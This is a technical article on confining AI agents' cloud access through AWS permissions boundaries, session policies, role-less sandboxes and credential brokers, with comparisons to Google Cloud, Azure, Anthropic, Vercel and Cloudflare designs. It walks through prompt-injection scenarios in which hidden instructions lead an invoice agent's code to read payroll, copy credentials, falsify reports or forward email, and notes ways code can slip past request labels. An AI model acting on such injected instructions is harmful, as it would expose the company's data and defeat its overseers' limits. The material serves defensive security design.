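Google Cloud has a feature with a similar name, the principal access boundary, but it limits which resources an identity can reach, not which actions it can take. *Principal access boundary policies* explains that each policy lists projects (Google Cloud's basic containers for resources), folders or whole organizations. If the invoice agent ran on Google Cloud, the company could use this feature to confine it to the project that holds the invoices, but not to confine it to one bucket within that project or to stop it deleting files there.

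Like a permissions boundary, a principal access boundary in Google Cloud grants no permissions. An administrator binds it to a set of identities, such as all the service accounts in a project. Agent identities are also a separate type in Google Cloud, so an administrator can bind one boundary to all the agents in a project without naming each one.

When several of these policies apply to the same identity, Google Cloud combines them, so the identity can reach any resource that at least one policy lists. An administrator who attaches a second policy to restrict an agent further may therefore widen its access by mistake. Removing the last policy removes all limits on which resources the identity can reach, though it still needs permission to use them.

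The feature also covers only some permissions. Each policy's enforcement version determines which permissions it can block. In Google Cloud's example, a policy confines a user to her own organization, but its version can't block the permission to take snapshots of data-processing jobs, so she can still use that permission in other organizations. Newer versions block more permissions, but customers have to update their policies to use them. Google Cloud advises against updating automatically because a new version could unexpectedly cut off access that people need.

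Google Cloud customers can use deny policies to limit actions. According to Google Cloud's *IAM policy types*, the system checks principal access boundaries first, then deny policies, and then the allow policies that grant access. A customer who wants the effect of an AWS permissions boundary would probably need both principal access boundaries and deny policies.

Azure has no direct equivalent of a permissions boundary. Its closest feature is the deny assignment, which blocks particular actions for a user, group or managed identity even if another assignment grants them. Like an explicit deny in AWS, it blocks only the actions it covers, so it can't set the maximum permissions an identity may have.

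As of December 2025, customers also couldn't create deny assignments directly, according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*. They could get Azure to create one by choosing deny settings for a deployment stack, a group of resources that Azure manages as a unit. Those settings protect the resources in the stack, so a company could use them to stop an agent from deleting a database there, but not to cap the permissions the agent's identity might be granted elsewhere.

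## How boundaries and least-privilege policies work together

A role needs both a tight policy and a permissions boundary. The policy lists what the agent's task needs now, and the boundary limits the permissions anyone can grant by adding to that policy later.

### Who writes each document

As AWS recommends, the invoice company's developers write the agent's policy and the security team writes the boundary. In an AWS example, the central team's boundary is limited to actions that read and write data, because most applications only sometimes need to create or delete infrastructure. The team adds actions to the boundary as the company adopts new AWS services.

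At the invoice company, the developers change the agent's policy whenever its task changes. The security team changes the boundary only when it decides that agents working on invoices need access to something new. A permission granted by mistake in the policy takes effect only if the boundary also allows the action, and two teams making changes for different reasons are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one administrator could edit both documents, they might widen both when in a hurry.

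### A hurried grant and its correction

Suppose the invoice agent starts with its least-privilege policy, and no bucket policy affects its access. The company then asks it to compare charges with the purchasing team's price lists in the `example-prices` bucket. Nobody updates the agent's policy, so AWS refuses the first request for a price list and the comparison fails.

An administrator who wants the check finished by morning adds a statement that allows `s3:*` on every resource. Some time later, a colleague replaces it with permission to read the price lists, and the security team adds the same permission to the boundary. The agent's permissions for its model, logs and image stay the same throughout, but its access to S3 changes:

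| Stage | S3 access without a boundary | S3 access with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Tight policy | Read "incoming" and write "reports" | The same |
| Hurried grant | Every S3 action on every bucket in the account, including payroll | Read everything in the invoice bucket, and write "reports" and "charts" |
| Correction | Read "incoming" and the price lists, and write "reports" | The same, once the boundary allows the price lists |

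Without a boundary, the hurried grant fixes the error but also lets code in the sandbox read payroll files, delete invoices and change who can use each bucket. The code could also copy invoices to an attacker's bucket in another account if that bucket's policy allowed it. These permissions apply immediately, even to sessions already running.

With the boundary, the grant adds much less. The agent can now read its earlier reports and save charts, but it can't reach payroll or delete anything. It still can't read the price lists, because the boundary doesn't include them. The administrator has to ask the security team for help, and the team can then find out what the agent needs.

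The colleague who corrects the policy has to remove the broad statement. Adding a narrow statement beside it would change nothing, because the broad one would still apply.

Such corrections often come late. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns of "steady privilege creep that no single review catches". It says agents' permissions can drift much faster than people's as developers add tools and change prompts, so a yearly review designed for employees is too slow. The hurried grant could stay in place for months, and the boundary would limit it throughout.

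### Policy tight or broad, boundary present or absent

How much the boundary helps depends on whether the company is worried about someone misusing the credentials today or about a later change to the policy. In this table, "tight" means the agent's original policy and "broad" means the same policy with `s3:*` on every resource.

| Policy today | Boundary | What code can do in S3 today | What it could do if someone added `s3:*` next month |
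|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Absent | What the task needs | Anything |
| Tight | Present | What the task needs | What the boundary allows |
| Broad | Absent | Anything | Anything |
| Broad | Present | What the boundary allows | What the boundary allows |

With a tight policy, the boundary removes none of the policy's permissions today, because it allows all of them. If a hidden instruction takes effect tonight, the code can read every invoice under "incoming" and falsify reports, with or without the boundary. To reduce that risk, the company has to narrow the policy, issue narrower credentials or keep credentials out of the sandbox. The boundary could still block some access today if a bucket policy granted the role permissions that its own policy lacked.

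A boundary immediately limits a role that has a broad policy, but the role still has more access than its task needs. If an administrator attached AWS's `AdministratorAccess` policy, which allows every action on every resource, the invoice agent could do everything the boundary allows. It could call any model, write false entries in other agents' logs and download every agent's image in the account.

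AWS suggests a boundary for each group of applications with similar functions. If the security team instead made the boundary as narrow as the agent's policy, it would need a separate boundary for each agent, and every new task would require the same edit to both the policy and the boundary. People would soon get used to approving both edits together.

### Letting developers create roles

AWS introduced permissions boundaries mainly to let developers create roles safely. A central team that has to write every role becomes a bottleneck and often doesn't know what each application needs. But a developer who can create roles and write their policies could give a role full access to the account.

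The security team can prevent this by requiring an approved boundary. The statement below does so for people or programs that deploy the invoice company's agents:

```json
{
  "Sid": "ManageBoundedAgentRoles",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "iam:CreateRole",
    "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
    "iam:DetachRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePolicy",
    "iam:DeleteRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
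  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agents/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/InvoiceAgentBoundary"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition checks the boundary in the request when a developer creates a role, and the boundary already on the role when a developer changes its policies. In the resource, `agents/` is a path, a prefix that groups roles. The security team can list several approved boundaries in the condition and let developers choose among them.

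In an AWS example, an administrator named María lets her colleague Zhang create users only if he attaches a specific permissions boundary to them. Zhang forgets her instructions and tries to create a user without the boundary. AWS denies the request, and he succeeds only after selecting the required boundary.

### Protecting the boundary

Requiring a boundary at creation isn't enough. A developer could create a role correctly and then remove its boundary, or use a different role that never had one. The security team therefore has to withhold or restrict these permissions:

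| Permission | What it could allow | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| `iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary` | Removing a role's boundary | Deny it for all roles |
| `iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary` | Replacing the boundary with a broader one | Allow only approved boundaries |
| `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`, `iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion`, `iam:DeletePolicyVersion`, `iam:DeletePolicy` | Rewriting the boundary or restoring an older, broader version | Deny them for the boundary policy |
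| `iam:AttachRolePolicy`, `iam:PutRolePolicy` | Adding permissions to a role without a boundary | Allow them only for roles with an approved boundary |
| `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` | Changing who may assume a more powerful role | Allow it only under a path where every role has a boundary |
| `sts:AssumeRole`, `iam:PassRole` | Using a more powerful role directly or through a service | Allow them only for specific roles or paths |
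| `iam:CreateUser`, `iam:CreateAccessKey`, `iam:CreateLoginProfile` | Creating a user without a boundary, or signing in as a more powerful user | Don't grant them to people or programs that only deploy agents |

AWS's list of IAM actions includes the boundary condition for creating a role or attaching a policy to one, but not for creating a policy or a new version of one. The security team has to restrict the last two actions by naming the policies they apply to. The restrictions should cover any policies on roles outside the `agents/` path, because a developer who can edit such a policy can expand the permissions of a role that has no boundary.

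Published sample policies don't always block every way around a boundary. The sample in AWS re:Post's *How to guide AI agents to use your IAM permission boundaries* blocks role changes without the approved boundary and edits to the boundary, but it doesn't block removing the boundary from a role. A developer whose other policies allowed removal could create a role with the boundary and a broad policy, then remove the boundary.

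In AWS's example, María explicitly denies Zhang permission to remove boundaries but lets him reset passwords and create access keys for any user except her. If the company had a second administrator with an IAM user, Zhang could gain that person's permissions. A company that adapts the example has to protect all of its administrators from these actions.

### An agent that manages IAM

The invoice agent has no IAM permissions, so it can't change its own policy. Suppose the company also builds a platform agent that sets up other agents and creates their roles. A mistake or a hidden instruction could lead the platform agent to create a role with far too much access.

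AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes a deployment role that could serve as a model. The role has the `AdministratorAccess` policy, but its boundary allows only five services and some management of roles under one path, so its effective permissions are the ones the boundary allows. The role can create another role only if the new one has the same boundary. That condition would also apply to any roles the new role created, so none of them could exceed the original limit. The boundary also omits the actions for removing or editing it, so the role can't do either, despite its administrator policy.

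This design doesn't keep the platform agent to a narrow task. The agent can create a role with any permission the boundary allows, and if it can also get code to run under that role, it can use those permissions itself. AWS points out the same problem with Zhang, who can't use S3 but can create a user who can, so María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3".

For an agent that manages IAM, the boundary on the roles it creates is therefore a more realistic limit than its own policy. The security team should write that boundary as carefully as a least-privilege policy. One statement in AWS's sample boundary allows every action in five services, including S3, and AWS labels it "overly permissive".

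A further safeguard in María's example is to use two different boundaries. The platform agent's own boundary would allow it to manage roles but not read invoices. The boundary on the roles it creates would allow access to invoices but no IAM actions, so the new agents couldn't create roles of their own.

The platform agent should also be unable to assume the roles it creates. It writes their trust policies, so it could name its own role session as a trusted principal. Leaving `sts:AssumeRole` out of the agent's permissions boundary might not prevent this, because of the exception for grants to a session, but an explicit deny would.

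Passing roles is harder to restrict because the platform agent has to pass a role to AgentCore each time it sets up an agent. The platform agent could start an agent with harmful code and a role with access to invoices. To prevent this, the company could have a person review the code and the role together before a separate deployment system starts the agent.

### Whether every agent role needs a boundary

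In its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of advice on designing agents, AWS recommends boundaries on all agent roles. It argues that a boundary helps prevent privilege escalation because it limits a role's permissions even if someone modifies the role's policies. It also warns that agents without boundaries could create or modify IAM policies to increase their own permissions. This second reason applies only to agents with IAM permissions, but the first applies to any agent whose policy people might edit.

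The AWS Lens has a five-level scale for how well an organization manages agents' permissions. Separate roles and initial least-privilege policies come at level two, short-lived credentials with session policies at level three, and boundaries on every agent role only at level four.

Boundaries work best on roles that only agents use, according to AWS. If a developer lets a coding assistant use their own role, a boundary on that role restricts the developer too.

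#### Redundancy

A company might reasonably spend its time on the policy instead of a boundary if only the security team can edit the policy and it reviews every change. A boundary removes no permissions that a correct policy grants, and because the same people would control both documents, it would help only if they missed a mistake in the policy that they had ruled out in the boundary. This argument is weak when developers can change the policy themselves, as they can at the invoice company.

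#### Maintenance

Sonrai Security's *Why SCPs Beat Permission Boundaries for Org-Wide Least Privilege* argues that boundaries don't scale, because a company has to attach one to each role and missing one leaves a gap. Sonrai, which sells software for managing cloud permissions, notes that automated systems create many roles outside the reviews companies designed for people.

Requiring a boundary at creation prevents most gaps among new roles, provided the requirement also applies to the automated systems. For existing roles, AWS suggests tagging every role intended for an agent, which helps a security team find those without boundaries. The CDK deployment tool has a setting that attaches a boundary to every role in a deployment, including roles it creates automatically. Terraform, another widely used deployment tool, has no equivalent, so developers have to include the boundary in each role's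 configuration or use a shared template.

Keeping the contents of the boundaries up to date is harder to automate. AWS acknowledges that a complete list of permissions for a deployment role is difficult to write and may exceed the policy length limit, while an incomplete list can severely slow developers down. A broader boundary needs updating less often, but it also blocks fewer permissions granted by mistake.

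#### Confusing access failures

Boundaries can make it hard to tell why AWS refused a request. The administrator who granted `s3:*` might reasonably have expected the price check to work. *AWS Permission Boundaries for Dummies*, a guide from the security company FireMon, says its author took a couple of years to understand boundaries. One early misunderstanding was that a boundary could contain only a Deny statement for the forbidden action. Such a boundary blocks almost everything, because a boundary must also allow whatever the role should be able to do.

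AI coding agents make a related mistake, often writing roles that AWS refuses to create. AWS re:Post attributes this to their training on public code samples, most of which don't include boundaries this way. It suggests giving the agent written instructions that name the required boundary. The instructions reduce failed attempts, and the IAM condition still enforces the rule if the agent ignores them.

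Administrators need similar instructions, such as to check the boundary before widening a policy that already appears to allow a request. The extra work is usually a smaller problem than an unnoticed grant to every bucket in the account.

#### False assurance

A boundary can also create false confidence. Developers may leave a policy broad because they expect the boundary to limit it. An audit that only checks whether each role has a boundary would pass a role whose boundary allows everything.

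The boundary may even be on the wrong role. AWS re:Post's *IAM permission boundary does not prevent CDK escalating privilege access* explains that the CDK passes a separate role to CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, and that this role has `AdministratorAccess` by default. A boundary on the developer who starts the deployment doesn't limit what CloudFormation does with that role. Customers can attach a boundary to the deployment role when they first set up the CDK in an account.

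To check for these problems, the company could set up the invoice agent's role in a test account with a policy that allows it to read a payroll file and replace an invoice, then use the role to try both. If either request succeeds, the boundary isn't working as intended. The risk of false assurance is a reason to test boundaries and keep narrowing policies rather than leave boundaries out.

### When an organization-wide policy works better

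A service control policy (SCP) automatically covers any role created later, which avoids the problem of missed roles. AWS's *SEC03-BP05 Define permission guardrails for your organization* (2024) recommends putting different kinds of work in separate accounts, then using SCPs to reduce the maximum permissions in those accounts.

If the invoice company kept all its agents in one account, an SCP could block every service that none of them uses. This would provide some of a boundary's protection with much less upkeep. AWS also suggests using SCPs to help prevent agents from assuming roles meant for people.

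An SCP is less suitable when identities in the same account need different limits, as the invoice agent and the payroll application do. FireMon notes that SCPs also require an AWS organization, while boundaries work in any account.

The two controls also protect against different people. Barking Iguana, a personal blog, notes that a boundary doesn't protect against a careless or compromised account administrator, because whoever can attach the boundary can also change it. Nobody in a member account can change an SCP, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. The blog therefore recommends using both. The invoice company could combine them by writing an SCP that stops everyone except the security team's role from removing or editing boundaries.

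A mistake in an SCP can do more damage because it affects whole accounts. Sonrai, which sells a product to address this problem, reports that many companies delay using SCPs to enforce least privilege because they fear breaking production systems. AWS also strongly advises testing SCPs before applying them across an organization. It suggests moving accounts into a test group one at a time or in small numbers, and checking which services each account uses.

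Customers can't put a permissions boundary on a service-linked role, according to AWS's *PutRolePermissionsBoundary*, and SCPs don't affect those roles either. SCPs also don't affect users and roles in the organization's management account, so a company that relies on SCPs to restrict its agents shouldn't run them there.

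## Task-specific credentials and sandboxes that hold none

Even a carefully limited role lets the invoice agent read every supplier's invoices during a task that involves only three from one supplier. According to AWS, AgentCore Runtime has no setting that narrows an execution role for a single invocation. The company can instead issue separate credentials for each task or keep AWS credentials away from the model's code.

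### Credentials for one supplier's invoices

A program that assumes a role can narrow the resulting session. Suppose the company sorts its invoices by supplier, so that supplier 17's files are under `incoming/supplier-17/`. It also creates a second role, the data role, which can read everything under "incoming" and write everything under "reports". For a task that concerns supplier 17, a program assumes the data role with this session policy:

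```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/supplier-17/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/reports/supplier-17/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The session can do only what both this policy and the data role's own policies allow. Code with these credentials can't read supplier 18's invoices unless a bucket policy grants it more access. Session policies can have at most 2,048 characters (AWS, *AssumeRole*), which is enough for one supplier but too few to list a hundred files by name.

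The company could use session tags instead. A session tag is a label, made up of a name and a value, that a program attaches to a session when it assumes the role. The data role's own policy can then refer to the tag:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/${aws:PrincipalTag/supplier}/*"
}
```

If the program sets the `supplier` tag to `supplier-17`, AWS fills in that value whenever it evaluates a request from the session. AWS recommends this method to software companies that must keep many customers' data separate, because one role can serve any number of customers.

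If a bug makes the program leave out the session policy, the session gets all of the data role's permissions, whereas leaving out the tag makes the task fail without exposing any files, because the statement above then matches none. Tags also let the company review one fixed policy instead of the code that writes a new policy for each task. A wrong tag value would still give the task access to the wrong supplier's files. According to AWS, a role's trust policy can require certain tags and restrict their values.

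With either method, a hidden instruction in supplier 17's invoice could falsify the report on supplier 17 but couldn't collect other suppliers' bank details. This comes close to the principle David C cites, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The company would also have to start a new AgentCore session for each supplier. Otherwise, files and credentials from one supplier's task could still be in the microVM when the agent reads the next supplier's invoice.

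### Short sessions and layers of identity

The Agentic AI Lens recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for these credentials. Fifteen minutes is the shortest session AWS allows when a program assumes a role. If the invoice check takes two minutes, someone who copied the credentials could use them for another 13 minutes, so limiting the damage still depends mainly on the session policy or tag. A longer task needs new credentials before the old ones expire, and the program that supplies them should first check that the task is still open.

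The Lens also separates the identities involved in an agent's request and recommends broad limits on the service identity, single-operation limits on the transaction identity, and person-specific limits on the user identity.

| Identity | What it is | Where the limits go | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service identity | The role the agent runs under | The role's policies and permissions boundary | The execution role |
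| Transaction identity | The context of one call to the agent | Session policies, session tags and conditions | Access to supplier 17's files for 15 minutes |
| User identity | The person the agent is acting for | Checks made by the service that holds the data | None, because a nightly schedule starts the agent |

When a person asks the agent for work, that person's identity matters. For example, a clerk may be allowed to see only her own department's invoices. AWS recommends passing her identity along as a signed token that other services can verify. This protects other departments' invoices only if the service that returns them checks the token.

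AWS warns against having the agent assume the clerk's own role instead. The agent would then have all her permissions for the whole session, including any unrelated to her question, and the logs would no longer clearly separate its actions from hers.

For permissions an agent needs only occasionally, the Lens suggests just-in-time access, in which a separate system grants a permission for one operation and then removes it. The retention agent could receive permission to delete files this way, after an employee approves the list.

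### Where the issuer has to run

These protections fail if the sandbox still has a broad role that can issue the narrow credentials. In AWS's sample code, the agent program assumes the second role from inside AgentCore Runtime. AWS calls the execution role the "trust anchor" for this arrangement.

If the invoice agent used this arrangement, code in its microVM could use the execution role's credentials to assume the data role without a session policy and read every supplier's invoices.

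Neither session tags nor shorter sessions would prevent this, because the code could set the tag to any supplier and keep opening new sessions. AWS's arrangement helps against a faulty tool that uses only the credentials it receives, but not against code that looks for others.

The company therefore has to make two changes. The issuer, which is the program that assumes the data role, must run outside the sandbox. The execution role must also lose its own access to the invoices and any permission to assume the data role. A task would then work as follows:

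1. The accounting application creates a task for supplier 17 and sends the task's number to the issuer, which could be a small Lambda function.
2. The issuer looks up the supplier in the accounting records.
3. It assumes the data role with the tag for supplier 17 and a limit of 15 minutes.
4. The accounting application passes the temporary credentials to a new session of the agent, along with the file names.
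5. The agent program and the model's code use these credentials to read the invoices and write the report.

The data role's trust policy names only the issuer's role. The execution role keeps its permissions for the model, logs and container image, and code in the microVM can still use those.

*Implement SaaS tenant isolation for Amazon S3*, by Ward, Periyathambi and Davis, describes a similar issuer for companies that store several customers' data in one bucket. The issuer, which they call a token vending machine, also runs as a Lambda function. AWS labels the pattern as suitable for a proof of concept or pilot, so a company would need to test it further before production.

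In the second step, the issuer looks up the supplier in the company's records instead of taking it from the agent. If the agent could request credentials for any supplier by name, a hidden instruction could change the name. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) of Vercel, which hosts web applications and sells sandboxes, make the same point about tools. They advise giving a support agent a tool that can reach only the current customer's data, because a prompt injection could change a customer number that the model supplies.

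The agent program also has to keep the credentials out of the prompt and the logs. It normally adds its input to the prompt, so the accounting application should send the credentials separately from the task text.

Customers on the newer version of AgentCore's Runtime platform may not need an issuer, because a policy on the execution role can limit each session to its own data. Developers who use a ready-made coding assistant can choose its credentials, but they can't change its code to use narrower ones for each task. AWS recommends that they choose a narrow role before starting the assistant, one to which the security team has attached a permissions boundary.

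### A tool sandbox without a role

The company could also move the model's code to a sandbox that has no AWS role. The agent program would stay on AgentCore Runtime and send the code to a custom Code Interpreter. AWS makes the interpreter's role optional, but the console procedure in *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* includes a step for specifying one. To avoid attaching a role, the company should create the interpreter through the API and then check that it has none.

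The agent program would fetch an invoice from S3 and send both the invoice and the model's code to the interpreter. The interpreter would return the calculated total, and the agent program would write the report. The execution role would need one new permission, to run code in that interpreter only. A wildcard in that permission could let the agent use other interpreters that do have roles.

This separation means that the agent's list of tools actually limits what it can access. Code in an interpreter without a role has no credentials for calling S3 directly, so the model can reach the company's bucket only through tools that the developers wrote. If the tool for reading invoices accepts only the current task's file names, the agent can't use it to open other invoices, even when following a hidden instruction.

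Ubl and Arora recommend separating the agent program from the code it generates, because putting both in one sandbox protects the systems outside it but leaves the agent's credentials available to the generated code.

The code can still do some harm. It could return a false total, or output text that the model then follows as an instruction. It could also send the invoice elsewhere if the interpreter has internet access. The agent program has to treat the code's output as untrusted, for example by accepting only a number where it expects a total.

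Moving data between the two sandboxes takes time. The delay hardly matters for a few invoices, but it could rule out the design for an agent that analyzes gigabytes of files, a use AWS suggests for the Code Interpreter.

### Credential brokers

Some sandboxed code has to call other services while it runs. A credential broker outside the sandbox lets it do so without holding credentials for those services. The broker checks each request from the code, then either adds the credentials to it or makes the call itself.

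#### Anthropic's vault and proxy

*Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a broker in the company's hosted agent service. The first version of the service kept the agent program, the code Claude wrote and the credentials in one container. To expose the credentials, a prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who got them could then start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign them work.

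Anthropic moved the agent program out of the container, so the sandbox became a tool that the program calls. When Claude needs an outside service, the request now takes this route:

1. Claude chooses a tool that an MCP server provides.
2. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the token to find the right credentials in a vault, a secure store outside the sandbox.
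4. The proxy calls the outside service with those credentials.

Neither the sandbox nor the agent program receives the service's credentials. For Git, however, Anthropic uses a repository's access token to copy the repository while setting up the sandbox, then builds the token into the sandbox's connection to that repository. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token, but it doesn't explain what prevents other code in the sandbox from reading it.

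Anthropic considered narrower credentials but decided they weren't enough, because a limited token is safe only if its designers correctly judged what the model could do with it. Anthropic expects such judgments to go out of date as its models improve.

#### Vercel's firewall

Vercel puts its broker in the network. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes a firewall that runs on the host, outside the microVM, where the sandboxed code can't change it. It handles a request to a service that needs a key as follows:

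1. When the sandbox starts, the firewall creates a certificate authority for it. This lets the firewall decrypt selected connections without causing errors in the sandbox's programs.
2. Code in the sandbox sends an ordinary request without the real key, and the host redirects it to the firewall.
3. The firewall checks the service's name and network address against the sandbox's rules.
4. If the rules include a key for that service, the firewall decrypts the request. It can also check the path and method, which show what the request is asking the service to do.
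5. The firewall adds the key, replacing any that the code supplied, and sends the request to the service over a new encrypted connection.

Other permitted connections pass through without decryption. The firewall discards the certificate authority when the sandbox stops.

The firewall replaces the key that the code sends, which blocks an attack that a role's permissions can't. A hidden instruction could include a key for an attacker's account at a permitted service, so that the code uploads invoices there. Because the firewall overwrites that key with the company's, the invoices go to the company's account instead.

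The customer still has to write precise rules. Tuttle presents a sample policy that is supposed to add a key for only one operation. But the sample specifies only the service, not a path or method, so it appears to add the key to every request the code sends to that service.

For decisions that fixed rules can't express, Vercel can forward requests to a proxy that the customer runs. Each request carries a signed token that identifies the sandbox. The proxy can use the token to apply different rules to each user or to obtain a narrow credential for that sandbox.

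#### Similar designs

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that customers can program. Cloudflare identifies which sandbox sent each request. In one example, the proxy adds the sandbox's identifier to the start of every file name, so each sandbox can read only its own part of a shared store. The proxy can also change its rules while the sandbox is running. For example, it might allow downloads of software libraries during setup, then block all web requests before the agent starts work.

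Docker's *Manage credentials* covers sandboxes on a developer's own computer. Programs in these sandboxes receive a placeholder instead of the real key, and a proxy on the computer replaces the placeholder with the key as each request leaves. Anthropic suggests a similar proxy for customers who want extra protection around Claude Code, its coding agent.

#### Brokers for AWS services

Many web services only need a key added to each request, but AWS requires the caller to sign each one. A broker for S3 therefore has to sign the approved requests or fetch the files itself. The invoice company could run a small service with access to the bucket. The sandbox would send the service a file name, and the service would check that the file belonged to the current task before returning it.

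The agent's microVM would still have some credentials, because AgentCore Runtime requires an execution role. The company would limit that role to the permissions the platform needs and permission to call the model and the broker.

AgentCore Gateway can also act as a broker. Each gateway has a single execution role, and AWS says this role needs the permissions for everything behind the gateway. If the invoice agent and the payment agent shared a gateway, its role could both read invoices and approve transfers, and only the gateway's rules would stop each agent from using the other's permissions. Two gateways would take more work to maintain, but each role would have fewer permissions.

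AWS offers AgentCore Identity to store keys and tokens for services outside AWS, such as Slack and GitHub. AWS says AgentCore Identity keeps credentials out of an agent's code and logs. But if the agent program retrieves a token and calls the outside service itself, the token is in the microVM. Something outside the microVM has to make the call to keep the token out.

### What a broker leaves open

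A broker keeps credentials out of the sandbox, so someone who copied everything in it would get no key to use later or from another computer. But code in the sandbox can still use the credentials through the broker. Ubl and Arora say their proxy prevents theft of the credentials but not misuse while the sandbox is running.

If the broker's rules allow the payment agent to approve transfers, manipulated code can approve a fraudulent one without having access to a credential. The broker would then be the confused deputy. It might check the amount and the supplier, but it can't determine why the code sent the request. AWS has the same limitation when it evaluates a policy.

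The code can therefore do only what the broker's rules and credentials both allow. A broker that signed every S3 request would let the code do anything in S3 that the broker's role permits. The rules need the same care as a least-privilege policy, and the role should be narrow in case a rule is wrong. Tuttle likewise recommends least privilege for the keys that Vercel's firewall adds.

Anthropic's argument against relying on narrow credentials is weaker because whoever writes a broker's rules also has to judge what a model could do with the permitted operations, and that judgment can go out of date too. The better argument for a broker is that it prevents the model from copying the credential, however capable the model is.

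A broker can also set limits that the outside service doesn't offer. For example, the invoice agent's key for its exchange-rate service might let the holder change the company's subscription as well as request rates, but a broker could permit only the rate requests.

A broker that serves many agents holds all their credentials, so a flaw in it could expose more than a flaw in one sandbox. The broker also has to identify each sandbox reliably. If it accepted an identifier that the sandboxed code wrote into the request, one agent could use another's credentials.

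### Comparing the designs

The table shows what the company would gain and pay with each design.

| Design | What misled code can still do | How logs link a request to a user or task | Added delay | Engineering work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role for all tasks, in the sandbox | Anything the role allows, and copy its credentials | They show the role, but not the task | None | Little |
| Narrow session from an outside issuer | Anything this task allows, and copy credentials that soon expire | The issuer can put the task or user in the session's details | One extra step at the start of each task | An issuer, and files sorted to match the tasks |
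| Tool sandbox without a role | Return false results, or leak the data it received | The agent program has to record the task for each request | Starting a second sandbox and moving data to it | Splitting the agent program from the code |
| Credential broker | Anything the broker's rules allow while the sandbox runs | The broker can record the sandbox, user and request | One extra step for each request | Rules for every service, and a broker to run and protect |

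An issuer can identify the task in CloudTrail, AWS's own log, by naming the session when it assumes a role. It can also set a source identity, such as a user's name, which stays the same if the session later assumes another role. Because the issuer chooses both, code that receives the credentials can't change them for that session.

There is little published evidence about how much delay the proxy adds. Cloudflare runs its proxy on the same machine as the sandbox and calls the added delay "extremely minimal", but gives no figure. Anthropic reports that moving the agent program out of the sandbox cut the median wait before agents started responding by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90%, because the model could start without waiting for a container. These figures show that separation can save time overall, but they don't measure how long the proxy takes.

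The amount of engineering work depends mainly on how much the platform provides. A customer of Vercel or Cloudflare can configure a broker with a few lines of code. Cloudflare, which benefits from this comparison, says that companies building their own have to intercept all of a sandbox's traffic and forward it efficiently, and that neither is easy.

For the invoice agent, a Code Interpreter without a role is probably the best choice. Each task involves a few small files, and the model's code only does arithmetic, so it doesn't need to call any service. The company could also give the agent program credentials for one supplier at a time, in case the program's own tools have a flaw. A broker would be worth the effort for a coding agent that has to download libraries, update repositories and call several outside services.

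### Marking requests that come from agents

Many coding assistants run under a developer's own role. AWS's own MCP servers add two labels to requests, which let a policy deny the assistant some actions that the developer may take, such as deleting files. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` shows that a request came through one of these servers. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the server's name, so a policy can allow some actions only through a particular server.

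CloudTrail records the server's name in place of the caller's network address, which helps investigators find an agent's requests. AWS classes these requests as data events, so customers have to turn on logging for them.

But the labels describe only the route a request took, so code that holds the credentials can avoid them by calling AWS directly.

Session tags don't have this weakness, because they are attached to the credentials. Suppose an issuer outside the sandbox tags a session `AccessType=AI` and gives the code only that session's credentials. Every request the code signs with them has the tag, so a policy that denies deletion to sessions with this tag also blocks deletions made through direct calls.

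Code could still avoid the tag if it had other credentials, such as the developer's, or if it could open a new session itself. By default, a tag doesn't carry over when a session assumes another role. The issuer can make the tag transitive so that later sessions inherit it, and AWS then refuses any attempt to replace the inherited value.

These markers are less necessary when an agent has its own role. Only the invoice agent uses its execution role, so the company can treat every request under that role as the agent's, even if someone has copied the credentials. For a coding assistant, a separate role with no permission to delete files would block deletion through an MCP server or by a direct call, as long as the assistant can't reach the developer's credentials.

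## Excessive agency and how much of it permissions can prevent

A role that can't delete files could still let a misled assistant fill them with false data. The security organization OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) treats both kinds of damage as excessive agency, the risk that a model-based system does harm because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP lists excessive agency among the ten main security risks for applications that use language models.

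OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. Common triggers include hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection, which can come from a user, a compromised tool or another agent.

### The three causes

OWASP traces the damage to one or more of three root causes:

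- **Excessive functionality** means that the agent's tools can do things its task doesn't require. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions** means that a tool's identity can do too much in other systems. A tool that only reads a database might connect with an identity that can also alter and delete records.
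- **Excessive autonomy** means that the system takes high-impact actions without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking.

More than one cause can contribute to the same attack. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a person's email. Its developer chose a tool that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker emails the person a hidden instruction that makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A tool without the send function would prevent this, as would read-only access to the mailbox or a rule that the person must approve each outgoing message.

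Functionality and permissions are harder to separate for the invoice agent, because its model can write code that calls AWS directly. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs shell commands, and to build narrow ones instead. The invoice company has decided against that, so the agent's role has to limit what the agent can do in AWS, as a short list of tools does for other agents.

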